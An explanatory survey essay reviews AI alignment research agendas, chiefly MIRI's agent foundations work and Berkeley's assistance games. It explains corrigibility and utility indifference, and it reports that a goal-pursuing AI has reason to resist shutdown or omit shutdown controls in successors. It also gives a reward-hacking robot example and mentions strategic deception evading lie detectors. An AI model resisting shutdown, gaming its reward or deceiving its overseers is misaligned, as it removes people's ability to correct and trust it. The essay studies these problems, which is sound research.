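# Alignment research agendas in retrospect: what each promised and what it produced

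## What an agenda promises and how its results can be judged

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial-intelligence systems do what people intend, and also the research field that works on it. An alignment research agenda is a plan for work on part of that problem. Its authors name a difficulty, propose a method, and give a reason to expect the method to help. Researchers have written such plans since the early 2000s, and enough time has passed to compare the results of some with what their authors hoped for.

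*Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of Shallow Review's yearly survey of the field, lists several difficulties. One is that human values depend on context and are hard to state formally, and small errors in stating them could be catastrophic. Another is corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is hard to secure because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once switched off, and so has a reason to resist. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) adds scalable oversight, the task of keeping systems aligned when people cannot directly evaluate their work.

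Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a transformed total. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and nudges the weights to reduce its errors. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes how large networks start out unorganised and acquire internal structure during training. Nobody designs this structure, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out how it produces the network's behaviour.

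A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. They can then fit a linear probe to the activations from many true and many false sentences. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. If it also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses that information, which matters for any plan to read a model's knowledge from its activations.

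In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, a robot that empties the bin onto the floor and fills it again will score higher than one that cleans the room once. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well by means its designers did not intend.

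### Goals, intermediate results and by-products

There is no sharp line between an agenda and a set of papers on one theme. Shallow Review's *Methodology* explains how the survey's editors sorted a year of technical work, up to November 2025, into about 70 agendas. They could group work into an agenda because it shared similar methods, similar aims, or a common circle of leaders and collaborators. The results range from the closely coordinated Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic to "iterative alignment", which is enormous and has no leader. The loosely organised agendas are hard to judge in retrospect, because work without a plan cannot fall short of one. The agendas worth reviewing are those whose authors stated a problem, a method and a route from the method to safer AI (a "theory of change", in the field's jargon).

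An agenda's results can be sorted by how they relate to its stated goal, which is what its authors said at the start that they would achieve. Intermediate results are steps toward that goal, such as a proof for a simplified case or a demonstration that an obvious approach fails. Their value depends on whether anyone can take the remaining steps. By-products are useful results that the goal did not require. In a dialogue about mathematics by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a teacher defends proofs that miss their target: "Columbus did not reach India but he discovered something quite interesting." By-products deserve credit, but they are a poor argument for funding more work toward the original goal.

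### The yardsticks

The simplest test compares an agenda's results with its stated goal. This guards against the common practice of quietly dropping a goal and presenting whatever came next as the plan. But it penalizes ambitious teams, since a team that set out to solve alignment and proved three good theorems fails, while one that promised a small dataset and delivered it passes. Teams also change their goals for good reasons. Someone who wrote a plan in 2014 could not have known that language models would come to dominate the field.

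Funders presumably want to know an agenda's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, but nobody can observe this. If others were close to the same idea, its discoverer may have brought it forward by six months, and any estimate depends on assumptions about who else would have found it. People can even disagree about whether the impact was positive or negative. Some critics within the field hold that alignment researchers sped up AI capabilities more than they advanced safety. Others answer that this comparison requires knowing how fast capabilities would have grown without alignment research.

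Comparison with baselines is much more concrete. Researchers pick a downstream task, meaning a practical task defined without reference to the method, and compare the new method's performance on it with that of the simplest existing one. If a technique for interpreting networks ought to help catch lies, they can test it and an ordinary linear probe on the same unseen conversations and count the errors. But today's task stands in for a later, harder one. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes out its intention to lie could get a perfect score on a poorly designed benchmark and miss every strategic deception. And for a method meant for systems far more capable than today's, there may not yet be a task on which it could beat a baseline.

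Theorems don't have that problem, because a proof stays valid however models change. Their weak point is their assumptions, since a theorem can be correct and difficult to prove but not apply to any system that anyone will build. Reinforcement learning theorists, for example, long concentrated on problems small enough to list every state in a table, largely because proofs are easier there. So it helps to consider explanatory gain as well, meaning whether people now understand something they did not understand before. This is a matter of judgement, and people who spent years on a theory are likely to judge it generously. A rough check is whether researchers outside the group reason with the new concept or only cite it.

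Forecasts and failure criteria published in advance are valuable because a group cannot adjust them afterward to fit its results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, gave odds for its own plan. Most groups never say what would make them stop. A criterion can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether the group met it, or so easy that meeting it means little. Comparisons between groups can also be unfair, because a group that admits to long odds can look worse than one that gives no odds.

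Funders sometimes ask outside academics to review the work, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016 with papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These reviewers can find errors and say how hard a result was to get, but a good record in logic or statistics may not qualify them much to judge whether the result bears on AI systems that do not exist yet. Whoever commissions the review also chooses the papers and the questions.

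Adoption is easy to see, but it doesn't show that a method solved the problem that motivated it. Companies take up what improves their products, and a method can do that without solving the original problem. The standard example is training a model on human raters' approval and disapproval. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, said that all the leading AI companies were using this method and that it worked pretty well on the models of the time. It also reported that people working on the method widely agreed it probably would not scale to superhuman models, because human raters could not reliably judge their output.

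Postmortems, in which researchers describe what went right or wrong in their own work, can record dead ends that never reach a published paper. When authors admit that a project failed and that they could have known sooner, the admission is more credible because it goes against their interest. But authors choose which failures to report, and many change direction without announcing it. Shallow Review lists inactive agendas in a "Graveyard". For most of the agendas that had gone quiet or stopped, its editors had to ask the people involved about work they might have missed.

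LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, holds an annual review of posts that are by then one to two years old. LessWrong compares the process to peer review, and the delay is meant to let hype fade and flaws surface. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the round for 2024's posts, sets out the rules. Users nominate posts by voting, and a post with at least two positive votes goes on to a month of discussion. If it receives at least one written review, it goes to the final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of 4,826 posts, and that 196 ended with at least one review and a positive vote total. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, and the organisers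 weighted each vote by the voter's standing on the site.

Participants have pointed out flaws in the review. One commenter on the announcement objected that the process makes no attempt to falsify anything, and wanted a counterpart that would look for widely loved posts that turned out to be false. (Another replied that anyone can get that list by comparing the popular posts with the review's results.) Another complaint is that a post becomes eligible for the final vote once someone reviews it, even scathingly, so critics of a bad post may do better to keep quiet. The organisers evidently found criticism lacking, since they extended the discussion phase in the hope of more in-depth reviews, "especially critical ones" (*Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*). The review also assesses individual posts, which is the wrong unit for judging an agenda that may span dozens of posts and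 need a decade. And the voters largely belong to the community whose work they are assessing.

### When failure is not a mistake

These criteria all measure how an agenda turned out, not whether the researchers were right to choose it. An agenda that was unlikely to succeed may have been worth pursuing even if it failed.

Take an agenda that had a 20% chance of success at the start, and suppose that half of its possible successes should have come by now. Nothing has. Out of 100 agendas like it, 20 would succeed in the end, 10 of them by this date. That leaves 90 with nothing to show so far, of which 10 will still succeed:

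(0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

The chance has nearly halved, from 20% to about 11%, but is still well above zero. The size of the drop depends heavily on when successes were expected. The chance would fall to about 2% if nine tenths of the possible successes should have come by now, but would stay above 18% if only a tenth should have. If authors never say when they expect results, it is therefore very hard to tell how much a lack of results so far should lower their agenda's chance of success.

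An agenda's complete failure is weak evidence about whether the original decision to pursue it was a good one. Suppose an optimist gave the agenda a 20% chance of success and a sceptic gave it 1%. The optimist expected failure with probability 0.8 and the sceptic with probability 0.99, so a failure shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. Twelve failed agendas would shift the odds by a factor of about 13 if the failures were independent. They would not be, because agendas from the same period share assumptions about what advanced AI will look like, and a wrong assumption can make several of them fail at once.

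This arithmetic assumes that the agenda stays the same, but in practice researchers revise it when something fails. Lakatos's account of science addresses this kind of revision. He judged whole research programmes, which are sequences of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists adjust the belt rather than the core. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's laws and the known bodies could not account for a shift in Mercury's orbit, but they kept Newton's laws. Lakatos thought they were right to, even though Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

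Lakatos allowed researchers to keep a core claim after a failed test, but he distinguished progressive programmes from degenerating ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts novel facts that its predecessor did not, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It degenerates when the revisions only accommodate known failures. For example, an agenda's core claim might be that a model's beliefs sit in its activations in a form that simple tools can read. Suppose the first tool fails and the team proposes another. The programme is progressive if the revised account predicts something unexpected about a new model and an experiment confirms it, but degenerating if each revision only explains why the last test was unfair.

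The distinction is easier to apply in hindsight. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the earth goes round the sun, but nobody detected the shift for almost three centuries after he published in 1543. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that without a time limit, nobody can use the standard to decide when to give up. That seems right, and it is another reason for authors to name dates.

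### Tractable problems and important ones

The best-known attack on how the field chooses its problems is *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a postmortem by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It opens with the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth claims that most alignment researchers do the same by working on easy problems and neglecting those that might decide whether humanity survives.

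Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months' funding. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, the people who remain are those like Bob. In another of Wentworth's stories, an AI company executive who wants to race ahead hears two safety thinkers and adopts the one whose views are compatible with racing. If he is right, adoption by companies is an even worse measure of success than it looks. He also describes a psychological mechanism, "flinching away", in which a researcher glimpses the core of a problem, sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier and finds a justification later.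 His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, instead of undergraduates from effective-altruism student clubs, and to let them form a largely separate community.

Wentworth assumes, without arguing for it, that the popular work is useless, and refers readers to earlier essays, including Soares's *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. This leaves a gap in his argument because, as he notes, the selection model predicts a field full of tractable work whether or not that work is the right choice. The pattern alone therefore cannot show that anyone has chosen badly. When his post came up in LessWrong's review, one reviewer voted against it, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability and that he was wrong about the technical background of trainees in a leading research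 programme. Another found the flinching model insightful but doubted that researchers must always work backwards from the big problem.

The stronger argument against Wentworth is that research needs feedback. Without experiments, people can work on a problem for years with no sign of whether they are approaching something useful or only producing attractive mathematics. Researchers fool themselves easily, and concrete tests are the usual way to correct this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this view when it turned to more practical work in 2025. There is also an uncomfortable precedent in language and vision, where some specialists long maintained that neural networks captured only surface patterns and missed what was essential, while the networks kept improving.

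Defenders of basic research reply that major breakthroughs rarely had a stated path to use beforehand. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be for before he had worked it out, and a funder who insisted on a theory of change and results within ten years would have turned him down. This is a good argument against making every project pass a practical test. It is a weaker guide to choosing projects, because the examples are all successes and leave out the many people who followed their curiosity for a lifetime and found nothing.

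Much of the disagreement depends on who is judging. Insiders know which experiments failed and which claims their group no longer believes, but their careers are tied to the answer. Wentworth, whose example of people with real traction is a theory conference, pursues a theoretical agenda himself. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends interpretability as a member of that field, reporting a fast-growing number of successes alongside outside reactions that run from scepticism to dismissal. Outsiders have less at stake but usually less information. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says that its editors are not specialists in almost any of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. An outsider may also be criticising a plan that has since changed, and the criticism can be right about the old version without applying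 to the new one. Readers have to compare dates to tell which version the critic had read.

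## MIRI's agent foundations programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly describing the problems of AI safety to a wider public, then changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research. It released its research plan in December 2014, with six supporting papers. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) records that MIRI later retitled the plan "Agent Foundations" to prevent confusion with a second agenda, on machine learning. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), its researchers would spend about half their time on the second agenda from then on.

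### The case for theory first

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. It aimed for research that would make these challenges easier to meet later, and did not promise answers. It gave no dates or odds, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

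MIRI chose six topics. Four concern reliable reasoning: how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should choose between actions, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics and logic, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI called the last of these Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The other two topics are corrigibility and value specification, which is the problem of getting a system to learn what its operators want.

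MIRI argued for starting with theory because testing cannot cover every situation a very capable system will meet. It cited an evolutionary search program set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Engineers who had tested the program in a simulation without those computers would not have seen this solution.

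To be confident in such a system, researchers would need to know exactly what problem it should solve and why its particular design solves it. The second part must wait for a design, but Soares and Fallenstein thought work on the first could begin at once. They used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search backwards through the tree of all possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the full search know what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They acknowledged that practice often comes before theory, and that such early work might prove irrelevant.

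### Trusting a successor

In 2013, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already run into a difficulty with self-improving agents. They studied an agent that acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. They wanted it to "tile", meaning it would approve a successor built on the same principle, which would approve another, and so on.

The agent cannot check everything its successor will do, because then the successor would be no smarter than the agent. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If □φ stands for "the axioms prove φ", the agent needs to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ about the safety of an action. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it also proves φ. A consistent agent can therefore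 guarantee its successor's conclusions only where it could have proved them itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove □φ → φ, and "φ is false" is added as a further axiom. The enlarged system proves that the original axioms do not prove φ, which is the same as proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so the original axioms prove φ.

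An agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but the axioms then get weaker with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle, and Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models. The latter two knew that nobody expects a practical AI system to act only on formal proofs, but argued that many of the same obstacles reappear in simple systems that reason with probabilities.

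### Cooperation by proof

One of the programme's neatest positive results also used Löb's theorem, and concerned the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that play the game once, after reading each other's source code.

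Economists had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe but brittle, since two versions with trivial differences in their code will defect against each other. A program that simulates its opponent runs into an infinite regress when the opponent does the same. FairBot avoids both problems by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

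Take two FairBots written by different people. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Here □ means "provable in Peano Arithmetic", the standard axioms for whole numbers. The axioms prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B. This is what the two programs do: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1, with ∧ meaning "and".
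3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program finds it, and both cooperate. They avoid mutual defection because they look for proofs of cooperation and defect only by default. Mutual defection looks just as stable at first, since each program would fail to find a proof because the other failed too. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. The programs don't need to share any code, and the result holds even for some pairs that use different axioms. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements.

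FairBot misses a chance to gain by defecting, because it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it could not prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, because if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, FairBot could find a proof that the defector cooperates, and would then cooperate itself. The group also looked for a best possible program of this type and found several obstacles to defining one.

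These programs search through infinitely many proofs, so computers with limited resources need a different version of the theorem. Critch (2016) proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Researchers elsewhere have also used the result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which studies agents that choose their strategies after seeing the other agents' strategies, derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix. However, the theorem still applies only when someone can prove things about the opponent's behaviour, and no one knows how to do that for a large language model.

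### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone with the complete blueprint might still not know which chute the ball will take, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. A good theory would specify what probability that person should assign to each chute. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of initial probabilities for logical statements, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program could even approximate it.

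*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, was the main advance. It treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) program could carry out.

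A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The value is calculated over all the outcomes that the theorems published so far do not rule out. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader in this class can exploit the market. If the market kept pricing provable statements of some easily recognised type at 60 cents, a trader could buy each one and collect a dollar when its proof appeared. To prevent this, the market has to learn the pattern and raise its prices for later statements of that type towards a dollar before anyone has proved them. Similar arguments show that the prices converge and obey the laws of probability in the limit, and that the reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs. This last property partly addresses the problem of successors.

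Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds a trader to its list, caps how much each trader can lose, and searches for prices at which all their trades together can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. The search uses brute force, which is far too slow to be practical. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, so the prices could be absurd for longer than anyone could wait. The algorithm proves that such a reasoner is possible, as Shannon's tree did for ideal chess, but it has not yet led to practical shortcuts.

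### The shutdown button

The supporting paper *Corrigibility*, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong presented in 2015, reduced its topic to a toy problem. An agent has a shutdown button. It should shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent people from pressing it nor cause them to, make any successor it builds obey the button too, and otherwise do its normal job well.

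The paper examined Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being shut down. Let N be how well it scores at its normal job and S how well it scores at shutting down. After an action a, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

Here E stands for the expected value. With p as the probability of a press after action a, the value of a comes to

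(1 − p) · E[N | not pressed, a] + p · (E[S | pressed, a] + f(a)) = E[N | not pressed, a]

The probability p no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by keeping people from pressing the button. But the right-hand side also leaves out everything that happens after a press. If keeping the shutdown mechanism in a successor takes even slightly more resources than leaving it out, the agent will omit it. The agent may also want people to press the button whenever things go badly, because the cases without a press will then have better outcomes on average. The paper reported that none of its proposals met all the requirements, and left the problem open. The later off-switch game, from the assistance-games agenda, instead makes the agent uncertain about what people want.

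### Decisions by agents inside the world

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Under standard causal decision theory, the agent should treat the copy's choice as fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other, and defect. But the copy runs the same program, so it will make the same choice. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, and so should cooperate with its copy.

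Applying functional decision theory in general requires saying what else would be different if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not in fact give. This is easy enough for an exact copy. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked about a copy written in another programming language, or one that behaves identically only 98% of the time, and there is still no accepted answer. The theory therefore gives a clear verdict in the cases that motivated it, but nobody has defined the kind of counterfactual it depends on.

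*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, first published in 2018) presented most of the agenda's problems as consequences of the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. It added the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. The essay mainly explains open problems.

Garrabrant then tried to build better tools for them. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) introduced his Cartesian frames, which drop the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between agent and environment. A frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. The same physical situation can yield many tables, depending on where one draws the boundary.

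His finite factored sets, from 2021, are meant to recover the order of events from patterns of independence. For example, X and Y might be two bits, and Z might record whether they differ. If X and Z are the independent building blocks, then X depends only on itself, while Y depends on both X and Z, so X counts as earlier than Y. This method doesn't require labelling the variables with times or drawing a causal diagram first. These are real mathematical ideas, but neither has yet produced a method for making an AI system safer.

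### What remains of the 2014 problems

Soares and Fallenstein listed fifteen named problems. On the results above, five are partly solved and ten are open.

| Topic | Problems | State |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | Learning about a world that contains the learner; locating a goal's objects in a changing model of the world | Both open |
| Decision theory | A general theory of "what would happen if"; the same for the outputs of algorithms | Both open, although programs that read each other's code can cooperate |
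| Logical uncertainty | Reasoning about possibilities not yet ruled out by logic; initial probabilities for logical statements | Both partly solved, by logical induction in the long run |
| Successors | Trusting smarter agents; the Löbian obstacle | Both partly solved, in toy models and for logical inductors |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility; utility indifference; limiting an agent's impact | Utility indifference partly solved, the others open |
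| Value specification | Building layered world-models from raw data; spotting gaps in training examples; modelling the operator; moral uncertainty | All open |

The problem of initial probabilities is arguably solved, since the agenda required only something a limited reasoner could approximate. None of the four problems under value specification, the topic most directly about human values, is even partly solved.

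### Open Philanthropy's verdict

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to work out whether this research was worth funding. MIRI submitted what it considered its five best recent results, chosen partly to favour work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. Eight outside academics and several technical advisers wrote reviews, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

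The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought highly of a paper on reflection in a proof-checking system. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. That comparison covers a selection of five results, and the outside academics did not see logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. This may well be true, but it makes the reviews weaker evidence for or against progress.

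The advisers' view of the agenda's relevance has held up better. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are based on deep learning.

Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own assessment and credit for MIRI's early account of the alignment problem. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date. A year later Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw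 a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

Dewey published his own view in 2017. He agreed that existing formal accounts of reasoning were incomplete and that mistakes in powerful systems could do serious harm. But he doubted that avoiding those mistakes required a complete theory, since a system might instead learn to reason in ways that people approve of. He also noted that the work had little support among AI researchers, and thought MIRI was about the right size. MIRI's staff answered that they wanted to understand agency well enough to foresee and fix failures, and did not expect anyone to build an AI system directly from their equations. This aim is more plausible but harder to test, since it does not specify a system whose behaviour the theory should improve.

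### The unpublished research of 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI started a separate, mostly private line of research that people often confuse with agent foundations. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, described the part that most excited him as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that could be aligned, without relying on the training methods behind modern neural networks.

In December 2020 he wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the theory. MIRI was still publishing work on agent foundations, including Cartesian frames, and its staff had to explain that the announcement was not about that agenda. The admission is unusually frank, but outsiders cannot learn much from the failure without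 seeing the work.

### After MIRI

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and moved towards policy and communications in 2023. In January 2024 it announced that these would probably take priority over research. Later that year MIRI said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that its new aim was an international halt to frontier AI development. It also parted ways with its agent foundations team that year. This was a judgement about time more than about the theory, though a plan to put theory first depends on having enough time. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, has since called the team a "slam dunk" for its period and credited it with ideas that became basic to discussions of agency.

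Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, made a broader defence in 2026. He thinks that lasting scientific progress comes from new concepts, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for them. He counts cooperation through Löb's theorem among the deep insights that nobody has yet built on properly. He also accuses other parts of the field of accelerating AI capabilities. He says that Open Philanthropy judged MIRI by its prestige, and that Dewey deferred to the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risk seriously.

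Ngo is right that popularity among AI researchers in 2017 was poor evidence about whether the theory would matter, but that doesn't settle whether it describes anything people will build. One commenter objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics to describe it without wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin. Famous successes like these show that such a theory is possible, but they don't show that agent foundations is close to one.

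Slepnev, whose proof the cooperation paper had reproduced, gave the most telling reply. He did not think agent foundations had much to do with aligning the AI systems now in development. To him it was "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and he left others to decide whether it deserved funding. His doubt carries some weight because he has good reason to want the work to matter.

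The research continues on a smaller scale and is no longer centred on one organisation. Demski, who had worked at MIRI, still studies when agents can trust their successors. Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a small agent foundations research group, and Vanessa Kosoy pursues a related agenda based on learning theory. Ngo was fairly dismissive of the subject for several years and took it up only about two years before he defended it.

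## Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

MIRI's 2015 corrigibility paper tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch and left the problem open. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, soon proposed a different kind of agent, one that does not know its exact goal and has to learn it from people. The group included Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

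### A game with a hidden goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers which reward function that person is maximising. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using this method to align a robot. The first is that a robot that adopts the goals of someone who wants coffee will want coffee itself, which designers can fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving the person. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as if no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot is left on the heating plate.

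Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a random state of the world, s, and a random parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual value. At each step both players see the state, choose actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The next state depends on the current one and on both actions. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. More recent papers call such games assistance games.

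Both players receive the human's reward, so the human benefits from teaching the robot what she values, and the robot benefits from learning it. In one of the paper's examples, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, or 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

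In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and others extended the idea to reward functions that people write down. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines their method, inverse reward design, as inferring the true reward function from the designed one, the task the designer had in mind, and a set of possible true rewards. Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and gravel, writes a reward that penalises grass, and never thinks of lava. An ordinary robot treats lava as harmless because the reward doesn't penalise it. A robot using inverse reward design infers which true rewards would have led the designer to write this one for that test ground. Because the test ground had no lava, almost any value for lava fits. The robot also needs a rule for avoiding such unknowns, because if it only averaged over the possible values, it might still drive across the lava.

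### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Russell made the case for this approach to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He argued that such machines would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

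The formal support came from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, while the robot knows only the odds. The robot's options are worth:

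- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to a human who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, because the human stops the robot exactly when its action would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is very confident of one outcome.

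People make mistakes, however. If the human gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8

This still beats the alternatives. At an error rate above 3/7, or about 43%, the robot would do better to switch itself off.

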